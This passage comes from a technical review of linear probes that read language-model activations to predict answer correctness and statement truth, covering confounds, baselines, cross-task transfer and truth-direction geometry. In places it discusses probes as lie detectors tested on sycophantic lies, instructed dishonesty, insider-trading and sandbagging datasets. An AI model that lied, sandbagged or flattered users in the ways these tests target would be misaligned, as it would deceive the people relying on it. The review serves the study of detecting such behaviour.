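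Prompt length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its contribution, Di Cicco fitted a line predicting each of the activation's 2,560 entries from prompt length, subtracted the predictions and trained a new probe on what was left. This probe still reached 0.842.

### Four explanations for a high score

| What the probe may detect | Why it predicts correctness | Control |
|---|---|---|
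| Self-knowledge | The model has information about its own answer that an outsider lacks | Train the same probe on another model's activations |
| Question difficulty | Easy questions get more right answers | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| The model's own verdict | Models usually endorse their right answers | Test on answers that the model misjudges |
| Answer style | Right and wrong answers may differ in length or format | Train a classifier on length and format alone |

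### Question difficulty

Length is only one sign of a hard task. Di Cicco's tasks come from easy, medium and hard tiers, and the study doesn't measure how well the tier alone predicts success. Suppose the tiers were equally large and the model solved 80%, 35% and 5% of their tasks, for an average of 40%. A score that ranked tasks only by tier would have an AUROC of 0.85, about the same as the length-adjusted probe's 0.842. The probe's score may therefore reflect little besides task difficulty.

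*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe on activations with a difficulty baseline. Its questions fall into three categories, in which 62%, 33% and 20% of answers were correct. The probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest baseline that used prompt features and the category. Within two of the categories, the differences were +3.0 and −2.5 points. All three differences are within the noise, since accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data.

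Sampling several answers to each question allows a more direct test. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) sampled ten programs per problem from Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. It measured AUROC over all programs and over pairs of right and wrong programs for the same problem. When the test programs were in a different programming language from the training programs, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs but only 0.58 to 0.64 over the same-problem pairs. Most of the apparent success came from recognising problems that the model tends to fail.

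When the language stayed the same, however, the trained detectors reached 0.69 to 0.78 within problems on gpt-oss, so its activations contained some information about the particular program beyond the problem's difficulty.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested for self-knowledge by training classifiers to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. The classifiers used activations for the question alone, taken either from the model that answered or from another model. On standard tests, the answering model's own activations gave no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this is because models largely agree on which questions they get right. Questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong are therefore a better test of self-knowledge.

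### The model's own verdict

If a model's verdict on its answers is right 85% of the time, a probe that tracks only the verdict will be 85% accurate. It will also be wrong about every answer that the model misjudges. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested for this on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

1. Sample eight answers to each question, and pick one right and one wrong answer at random.
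2. Save the activation at the last token of each answer.
3. In a separate prompt, ask the model whether it believes the answer is correct. Keep the pair only if the probability of "yes" is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for both answers.
4. Fit a difference-of-means probe for correctness on mathematics questions and test it on questions about film actors, or the other way round.
5. In the test, use only right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

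In all eight tests, the probe ranked the wrong answers that the model had endorsed above the right answers that it had rejected, with AUROCs for correctness between 0.126 and 0.433. A correctness probe should do the reverse. The probe's scores tracked the model's verdicts even though Lu had trained it only on correctness labels and taken the activations before asking the model for a verdict.

Lu also fitted a separate direction for each property. Let A stand for right answers that the model endorses, B for right ones it rejects, C for wrong ones it endorses and D for wrong ones it rejects. With μ as the average activation of a group, the directions are

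w_verdict = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

w_correct = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

These are the AUROCs of each direction for its own property on B and C answers, averaged over the middle and later layers:

| Model | Verdict, maths → films | Verdict, films → maths | Correctness, maths → films | Correctness, films → maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
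| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The verdict direction transferred in every case, but the correctness direction never did. Even when the training and test questions came from the same subject, the correctness direction performed below chance in seven of eight cases, all except Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics.

The activations may still contain information about correctness beyond the verdict. Suppose an activation is o·u + s·v, where o is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and s is +1 for endorsed answers and −1 for rejected ones. Then w_correct points along u. A rejected right answer is at u − v and an endorsed wrong one is at v − u, so the right answer's score along u minus the wrong one's is 2(u·u − u·v). This is negative whenever u·v is larger than u·u, which can happen if the two directions overlap and the verdict has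 the larger effect. Logistic regression might cancel the overlap, but Lu tested only directions built from averages.

Lu's results also come only from cases where the model was confident of its verdicts and had given both right and wrong answers to the same question, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

### Answer style

Gulati and Wunder tested how well surface features alone predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Their classifier used seven features of each solution, such as the numbers of words, lines and digits. They trained it on either GSM8K (grade-school problems) or MATH (competition problems) and tested it on the other. Its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.80 across three models. A correctness probe that scores in that range may have learned only surface features like these.

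*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* tries to remove such shortcuts by having the probe judge an added "True" or "False" instead of the answer itself:

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

The four groups are equally large, so half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers have label 1. Answer length alone therefore can't predict the label. The study trained small neural networks with these labels on TriviaQA and tested them on two other datasets. In five of six cases, these networks did better than networks trained on plain right-or-wrong labels at the last token of the answer. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, AUROC on HaluEval was 0.745, compared with 0.654 for the plain labels. On TriviaQA, it was slightly lower (0.759 compared with 0.769). The two methods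 also used different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

Balancing the groups doesn't remove every shortcut. Suppose 70% of short answers are right, but only 30% of long ones. A network could predict label 1 for short answers followed by "True" and for long answers followed by "False". It would be correct 70% of the time using only the length and the added word.

A linear probe can't combine two features in this way unless the model has already combined them in its activations, so it can't compute the label from separate features for "the answer is right" and "the added word is True". Any weighted sum of those two features has the same average for both labels. This may be why the best linear probes reached only 0.711, 0.610 and 0.632 on TriviaQA for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, while the networks reached 0.759, 0.687 and 0.732. The gap doesn't show that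 the models represent correctness itself nonlinearly.

### The probability of "yes" as a baseline

A correctness probe is useful only if it predicts correctness better than the model's output does. The simplest baseline is to ask the model whether its answer is right. But comparing a probe's score with a yes/no verdict favors the probe, because a verdict can't rank two answers that both get a "yes".

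Suppose a model's probability of "yes" is 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 for three right answers, and 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 for three wrong ones. The verdict is "yes" all six times, so its AUROC is 0.5. The probability ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.89. The fair baseline is therefore

p(yes) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Gulati and Wunder computed both baselines for three model families under one protocol, in which each model judged its own solutions. These are the AUROCs:

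| Model and dataset | Yes/no verdict | p(yes) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 |

On Qwen's GSM8K answers, the probe scores 0.276 higher than the verdict but slightly lower than p(yes). Scores for p(yes) also vary much more between models on GSM8K than the probe's scores do. The probe's gain over p(yes) is largest on Llama, even though the probe scores lowest there, because Llama's p(yes) is so weak. A study that reports only the gain over a baseline could therefore make Llama look like the easiest of the three models to probe.

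The probe in this table is a group of small neural networks, not a linear probe. Logistic regression did worse than the networks in all 84 configurations that Gulati and Wunder tried. It was still at least 0.054 behind when each method had its best settings, so a linear probe would probably not beat p(yes) on Qwen.

The probe also has the advantage over p(yes) of learning from thousands of graded answers. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations add to a combination of output signals. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier exists in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. Knowing which identifier the question was about already gave an AUROC of 0.983 on that task for Qwen, so activations could add little.

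A weak baseline can make activations look far more informative. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a difference-of-means direction, fitted on 50 questions, to choose among the given answers to TruthfulQA questions. On five models, it chose the right answer 38 to 52 percentage points more often than picking the answer the model gave the highest probability. But TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions, so the most probable answer is often false, and p(yes) would have been a harder baseline. When the task was to judge answers one at a time, a direction found in the same way had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability.

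### Detecting an error and predicting a wrong answer

A probe can detect a mistake in the text without predicting whether the model's final answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, took 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. Linear probes distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC of at least 0.985 on four models, one of which was tested both with and without extended reasoning.

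They then applied the same probes to the altered problems only, to predict which inserted errors would make the model fail on a problem it had solved in the original version. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53.

This result is not very surprising, because the probes had learned to detect inserted errors and every problem in the second test contained one. They were not trained to tell whether the model would recover from an error. The test may also have had few failures to predict, since the models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the original problems. Researchers would have to train a probe on the final outcomes to find out whether the activations predict failure.

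There is little evidence on reasoning models. Probe results for Qwen3-4B were almost the same with extended reasoning switched on (0.989 for detection and 0.50 for failure), but the model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 12.8% on the original problems and from 27.9% to 1.2% on the altered ones. Reasoning normally helps with arithmetic, so the drop may indicate a problem with the set-up. Campos and colleagues included a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, but made it give its verdict immediately, because reasoning would have added about 1,100 tokens per program. Neither study shows how well a probe works when reasoning has improved the model's answer.

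### New wording, new exams and new programming languages

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed one feature of medical exam questions at a time. They supplied the answers themselves and asked four models with two to eight billion parameters whether each was correct. Their results are therefore about judging given answers, not about a model's own. Linear probes trained on textbook-style questions lost this much AUROC on average:

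| Change | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Rewritten as patient questions, clinical notes or casual text | 0.10 |
| Another exam dataset, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Another exam dataset, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The loss from rewriting ranged from 0.064 to 0.126 across models, with no clear relation to model size. The true loss may be larger, because Mishra and colleagues used the test questions to choose the best layer for each style, but kept the layer fixed for the new exams. Even on familiar questions, the probe only matched p(yes).

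Campos and colleagues trained linear probes for two targets: whether a program passes its tests, and whether the model's verdict on the program is right. They compared the probes with the model's confidence, measured as p(yes) for the first target and as the probability of its chosen verdict for the second. The last row for each target uses probes trained on the algorithmic puzzles in LiveCodeBench and tested on the practical tasks in BigCodeBench, which use software libraries.

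| Target and test data | Qwen3-Coder: probe | Qwen3-Coder: confidence | gpt-oss: probe | gpt-oss: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, same language | 0.878 | 0.759 | 0.859 | 0.696 |
| Program, new language | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| Program, new benchmark | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| Verdict, same language | 0.761 | 0.644 | 0.774 | 0.542 |
| Verdict, new language | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.536 |
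| Verdict, new benchmark | 0.480 | 0.552 | 0.478 | 0.598 |

When the probes predict whether a program works, switching to a new language lowers the gpt-oss probe's AUROC by almost twice as much as the Qwen probe's, and the gpt-oss probe loses its whole advantage over confidence. On the new benchmark, neither probe distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones.

To improve the probe, Campos and colleagues looked for six dimensions of the activation that control the verdict, by swapping them between two programs and checking that the verdict changed accordingly. A probe limited to these dimensions predicted verdict correctness in a new language better than the ordinary probe on Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.728 compared with 0.668, but slightly worse on gpt-oss, where it scored 0.646.

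Gulati and Wunder's probes also did worse on a new dataset. When trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse, they scored 0.04 to 0.27 AUROC lower than probes trained on the test dataset, and in five of six cases they did worse than p(yes). The largest drop was on Llama, where a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.595 on MATH, compared with 0.865 for one trained on MATH. The two datasets also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the difference in mathematics may not be the only cause of the drop.

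### Stronger models make fewer and different errors

Correctness probes are harder to compare between models than truth probes on a fixed set of statements, because the number of wrong answers available for training and testing depends on the model. In Gulati and Wunder's GSM8K training data, Gemma 3 12B got 5.7% of 7,466 problems wrong (about 425), while Llama 3.1 8B got 10.7% of 7,443 wrong (about 800), so the Gemma probe had about half as many errors to learn from. The test sets contained 80 Gemma errors and 233 Llama errors. With 80 errors, an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.025, nearly as large as the Gemma probe's advantage over p(yes) on GSM8K.

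The errors also differ in kind. A stronger model gets the easy problems right, so a larger share of its apparent errors comes from hard problems, ambiguous wording and mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 13 of the test problems, or 1%, have a wrong reference answer, and both models answer them correctly but are marked wrong. Those problems would make up 16% of Gemma's 80 errors but less than 6% of Llama's 233. A probe that detected real errors perfectly would then have an AUROC of 0.92 on Gemma and 0.97 on Llama, and Gemma would look harder to probe only because it is better at mathematics.

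Leaving out unfinished answers can also distort a comparison. On the MATH test set, Gulati and Wunder excluded 534 of Llama's 5,000 answers but only 51 of Qwen's for hitting the length limit. Counting these answers as errors would have raised Llama's error rate from 49% to 55%.

Researchers can reduce these distortions by training each probe on the same number of errors and checking the answer key on questions that strong models get "wrong". They can also test both probes only on questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so that the labels and difficulty match. But this excludes the questions that only one model got right, which are the best test of whether a probe detects self-knowledge, so researchers should report results on those separately.

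## Checking whether a model has one truth direction or several

A probe may fail on a new dataset because truth affects the model's activations differently there. Truth might shift them in one direction for statements about cities, another for negated sentences and a third for mathematics. A probe fitted to one of these directions can fail to distinguish true statements from false ones in the other cases, or can label them the wrong way round. The directions may be more similar in some models than in others.

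### Truth and negation as two components

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used two directions to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They approximate an activation as

h = m + t·G + t·p·P

Here m is the average activation for the dataset, t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. P is a truth direction that reverses for negated statements.

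| Statement | Activation minus m |
|---|---|
| True affirmative ("Paris is in France") | G + P |
| False affirmative ("Paris is in Spain") | −G − P |
| True negated ("Paris is not in Spain") | G − P |
| False negated ("Paris is not in France") | −G + P |

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements has the weights

w = (G + P) − (−G − P) = 2(G + P)

On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is

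w · 2(G − P) = 4(G + P)·(G − P) = 4(|G|² − |P|²)

The probe works on negations if G is longer than P and inverts if P is longer. The angle between G and P doesn't matter, because the cross terms cancel.

Suppose that G and P are at right angles and that activations also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. These lengths are illustrative, not measured:

| Length of G | Length of P | AUROC on affirmative statements | AUROC on negated statements |
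|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

The same method works on one model and gives reversed answers on the other, and tests on affirmative statements cannot distinguish the two models. To tell them apart, researchers can fit one difference-of-means direction on affirmative statements and another on negated ones. These directions are 2(G + P) and 2(G − P), so their sum is 4G and their difference is 4P. If the two directions have a negative dot product, a probe trained on affirmative statements will classify negated ones in reverse.

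Bürger and colleagues estimated G and P on layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, holding out one of six topics at a time for testing. On the held-out topic, G classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while P was accurate on affirmative statements but almost always wrong on negated ones. They found the same structure in the base version of LLaMA3-8B, in LLaMA2-13B-chat and in Gemma-7B-Instruct.

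The relative lengths of G and P also change from layer to layer. This explains why *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes on Llama-3.1-8B inverted on negations in the early layers, where P was dominant, and generalized once G became dominant. The study concludes that the two-direction structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing, which Bürger and colleagues happened to observe by choosing layer 12. A weaker model might reach that transition later or not at all, which could explain the negation failures that Bao and colleagues found on Llama-2-7B.

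Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes P from the difference of means, because it cancels in the averages. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that uses G and a separate direction for whether the statement is negated, so that the threshold can differ between the two forms. They compared it with logistic regression and with Burns and colleagues' unsupervised probe, both also trained on affirmative and negated statements. These are the accuracies on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct:

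| Test data | Classifier based on G | Logistic regression | Unsupervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| The model's own replies in role-play scenarios | 95% | 79% | 73% |

Separating G from P did no better than logistic regression on new topics. It did better only on new kinds of text, and by the most on the role-play replies. The role-play test had only 49 lies and 55 honest replies, and logistic regression's accuracy varied by about 8 points with the choice of training data.

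The same algebra applies whenever something other than negation reverses the relation between truth and a second feature. *The Truth Was Never Gone* draws this parallel for its secret-bit game, where the user's role takes the place of negation and the expected answer takes the place of P. A probe trained only on allies combines the truth and expected-answer components, and it inverts on rivals if the expected answer has the larger effect. This may be why ally-only probes worked fairly well on the models that gave every rival the same answer. That answer didn't depend on the secret bit, so it couldn't pull true and false cases in the wrong direction.

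### Structure beyond two directions

Bürger and colleagues also looked for truth-related directions beyond these two. They averaged the activations of true and false statements within each dataset and found the directions along which those averages varied most. With affirmative and negated statements, the first two directions explained just over 60% of the variation and matched G and P closely, with cosines of 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" didn't produce a prominent third direction.

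That still leaves a substantial share of the variation unexplained. After Bürger and colleagues removed G and P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth only within one topic, so they recommend weighting every topic equally in training.

G might be a combination of narrower features. Such a combination would work on the kinds of text that contributed to it but could fail on others. A reader raised this possibility in an Alignment Forum discussion of *Truth is Universal*, and Bürger replied that the evidence couldn't rule it out because nobody can test every kind of new text.

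### Correctness probes that don't transfer between tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that models have several separate truth directions. They trained logistic regression probes on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini to predict whether each model's own answers were correct. The seven datasets covered general knowledge (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), mathematics (GSM8K and SVAMP), biology and reading comprehension.

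Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed between other tasks. Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The probe directions for most pairs of tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the similarity between TriviaQA and NQ was above 0.7. When training pushed most probe weights to zero, the nonzero weights overlapped by less than 15% for most pairs.

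They also tested whether more varied training data would help:

- A probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task.
- The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also did worse.
- A more complex classifier, which combined 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.
- A probe trained on all seven tasks came only slightly short of the task-specific probes.

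Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled. The failures to transfer are solid evidence against a single direction that any dataset would reveal. The geometric evidence is weaker. A cosine of 0.5 is far above the value of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activations, so many of these pairs may have much in common. The overlap of nonzero weights is also hard to interpret, because this kind of training may keep different entries on different tasks even when those entries carry the same information.

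The choice of layer could also matter, because Azizian and colleagues used only the last layer and one at 75% of the model's depth, whereas truth probes often transfer best near the middle. Their labels also concern the model's own answers, so the probes may have learned signs of difficulty or answer style that differ between tasks, even if the model represents truth the same way across tasks.

Armstrong and colleagues found a similar separation that varied by model when they compared correctness directions for science questions, a high-school biology exam and TruthfulQA. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, every pair of directions had a cosine similarity between −0.15 and 0.15, while in Gemma-2-2B the directions partly aligned. Directions fitted on the science questions transferred to similar exam subjects but not to TruthfulQA.

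Each of these directions came from only 50 questions, and noise alone pushes cosines towards zero. A useful check is to split one dataset in half, fit a direction on each half and measure the cosine between them. If two directions for the same task have a cosine of only 0.4, a cosine of 0.3 between directions for different tasks suggests those directions are nearly the same.

### General and narrow directions in the same model

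*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both sides are partly right: a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one domain, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of them.

They tested this mainly on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with statements of five types:

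| Type of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | 99 < 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", about telling a jury the correct information |

Probes trained on any one of the five types of statement generalized well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The probes transferred less consistently to existing tests of role-play, insider trading and sandbagging.

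The probes failed on two new datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured one answer. They paired each case where the model switched to the expert's wrong answer with one where the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't identify the lie by detecting agreement alone.

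In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and true ones count as lies. A probe that perfectly followed literal truth would score 0 with these labels, so a probe can score low and still detect truth. But the probes' score of 0.55 means that they reliably followed neither literal truth nor the user's expectation. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, partly reversing true and false.

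Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern of transfer. They also found that sycophantic lies were closer to the other types in base models than in chat models.

### What joint training can and can't show

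A probe can work in every domain without using anything that the domains share. Suppose that truth moves only the first entry of the activation in one domain and only the second entry in another:

| Probe weights | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), trained on the first | works | chance |
| (0, 1), trained on the second | chance | works |
| (1, 1), trained on both | works | works |

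The joint probe adds the two separate directions together. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They take this as evidence that the directions are independent, while Ying and colleagues take similar success with joint training as evidence for a general direction.

A better way to distinguish the two explanations is to leave one domain out of training and test the probe on it. If truth moves only the third entry in the new domain, the probe with weights (1, 1, 0) will perform at chance there, whereas a direction shared by all the domains would still work. Azizian and colleagues ran this test and saw large drops in performance. The probe in Ying and colleagues' joint test had trained on examples from every domain, so it was not tested on an unseen one.

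The probes that transferred well between Ying and colleagues' types of statement were each trained on only one type, so their success can't come from adding up separate directions. Llama-3.3-70B therefore seems to have a shared direction for plain statements. For sycophantic lies, the evidence fits a sum of separate directions just as well as a shared one.

The expectation-inverted data also make it unclear what the joint probe detects. The probe has to score true statements high under an ordinary prompt and low under the dishonest one. A direction that reverses with the prompt, as P does with negation, can do this, but a direction for literal truth can't. The joint probe may therefore detect whether a reply fits the prompt's instructions. A monitor meant to detect false statements would be better trained without these labels.

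### Removing directions

If a probe finds one direction, removing it and training again shows whether others remain. For a direction v of length 1, the removal is

h′ = h − (h·v)v

This sets the activation's component along v to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Ying and colleagues repeated this in two stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains, remove its direction and train again. This produced five general directions at right angles to one another. The first classified logical statements with 85% accuracy and insider trading with 100%, and the other domains fell in between.
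2. Remove the general directions, as well as directions shared by several domains, and train separate probes on what is left in each domain. These still classified their own domain accurately but were near chance on the others.

A probe trained on one domain can therefore use features that work only in that domain, even when the same activations contain a more general direction.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues removed all the linear information about one type of truth and trained new probes on the other types. The new probes were still perfect on the type they were trained on, but fell to chance on the removed type. They transferred well to some of the remaining types and failed on others, depending on which type was removed and which was used for training. The removed information must have included directions that only some of the types share, since removing a single common direction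 would have affected them all alike.

A probe that succeeds on two or three new domains may therefore still fail on a fourth. Removing one truth direction also doesn't remove all of a model's information about truth, so a control experiment should check how well a new probe does after the removal.

### Whether the general direction affects answers

As Marks and Tegmark's steering tests showed, a direction that predicts truth may have little influence on what the model writes. Ying and colleagues tested their general and narrow directions on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added each direction to the model at layer 15 and measured the change in

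log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The domain-specific directions raised the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by an average of 0.05, which makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, which makes the correct answer about 7% less probable on the same measure. The changes were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, so the directions mostly adjusted its confidence rather than correcting its mistakes.

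One explanation Ying and colleagues suggest is that the general direction is a sum of narrow directions, and only the narrow ones affect the answer. The test may also have favoured the narrow directions, since many of them came from factual datasets and all the questions were factual. The general direction also included variation from sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered performance even more. All the effects were small, so this experiment is weak evidence about how the model produces its answers.

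### A better measure of similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension of the activations equally, but the activations barely vary along most dimensions. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations, which have 8,192 entries each, vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Two probes can have very different weights on the remaining dimensions and still give almost the same scores.

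Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by using Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Suppose activations have two independent entries with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is

(1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92

which suggests that the probes are almost opposites. The Mahalanobis value is

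(100 − 25) / (100 + 25) = 0.60

The probes agree on the first entry, which causes most of the variation in their scores, and disagree on the second, which hardly varies.

This value is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so researchers can calculate it by running both probes on the same examples, without computing the full covariance matrix.

Ying and colleagues compared probes for every pair of datasets and measured how well the similarity between two probes predicted the AUROC of a probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other. A linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), while a fit on ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. In simulations with five kinds of data, R² was always at least 0.95 for Mahalanobis similarity but fell as low as 0.01 for ordinary cosine similarity.

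Much of this close fit probably follows from the algebra. Let a be the probe from another dataset, b the probe trained on the target data, and δ the difference between the target's true and false averages. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear probe, makes b proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Then aᵀΣb is proportional to a·δ, the gap between the first probe's average scores on the target's true and false examples. The similarity therefore measures how well the first probe separates the target classes, which is almost what AUROC measures. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression, for which this holds only approximately, but the fit should still be close.

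The measure needs unlabelled data from the target setting to calculate Σ and labelled data to train the second probe. Anyone who has those labels can also measure the first probe's AUROC directly, so the similarity can't predict transfer to a setting without data. It is more useful for finding out why a probe failed:

| Result on the target data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine near 0, Mahalanobis value high | The probes differ mainly in dimensions that hardly vary, and the first one should transfer |
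| Mahalanobis value near 0, target probe accurate | The model separates the classes, but along a direction that the first probe doesn't use |
| Mahalanobis value clearly negative, target probe accurate | The first probe is inverted, perhaps because of a component like P |
| Target probe at chance | The comparison is meaningless, and the layer, token, labels or model may be at fault |

Researchers can also run this check without labels by correlating the scores of two existing probes on new text. A low correlation suggests that at least one probe isn't working on that text. A high correlation is less informative, since both probes could be following the same confound.

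Neither Azizian and colleagues nor Armstrong and colleagues used the Mahalanobis version of cosine similarity, so their low cosines don't show how much the probes differ in practice, although their transfer tests do.

### How many dimensions a probe needs

If correctness depends on several directions, a linear probe may capture only part of it. Evidence on how many dimensions matter is mixed. *The Confidence Manifold* studies nine models from five families and finds that the useful information lies in three to eight dimensions. It also reports that adding more dimensions makes performance worse and that nonlinear classifiers do no better than linear ones.

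*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* finds that transfer can need many more. It kept only the dimensions along which Gemma-2-2B's activations varied most on TriviaQA and trained small neural networks on them. These are the AUROCs:

| Dimensions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
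| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | not significant |

With 64 dimensions, the probe kept most of its performance on TriviaQA and HaluEval but lost almost half of its advantage over chance on PopQA. Choosing the number of dimensions on TriviaQA alone could therefore discard information that improves the probe's performance on other datasets.

These results don't necessarily mean that correctness itself takes up hundreds of dimensions, because the study ranked dimensions by how much the activations vary along them, not by how much they help predict correctness. A single useful direction could be spread over many low-variance dimensions, and the probe would lose it when they were removed. The experiment also covers only one model.

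### Why a truth direction forms in training

The number and strength of a model's truth directions presumably depend on its training. Ravfogel and colleagues explain how a linear truth signal could form because true statements tend to occur together. They checked for this tendency in news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Only 2.1% of the events were marked as definitely not having happened, but two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance.

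Their toy model learns from short sequences made up of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are right, and otherwise both are random. If the first attribute is wrong, a model that notices this can stop expecting the second to be right. With many possible attributes, the most it can gain in prediction is

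H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per sequence. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, so a model that rarely encounters falsehoods has little to gain from tracking truth. In the experiments, a higher share of true sequences delayed the truth signal, but it still appeared at 99.9%.

The toy model computes the signal in three steps:

1. It retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject.
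2. It compares this with the attribute in the text. If they match, they largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector than if they differ.
3. It divides the vector by its length, a standard operation called layer normalisation. Any part of the vector that is the same for true and false statements then becomes larger for true ones.

For example, suppose the vector is (1, 0) after a true statement, and (1, 2) or (1, −2) after a false one, depending on the fact. No linear probe can separate true from false, because (1, 0) lies halfway between the two false vectors. After normalisation, the first entry is 1 for the true statement and 0.45 for both false ones, so a linear probe can separate them.

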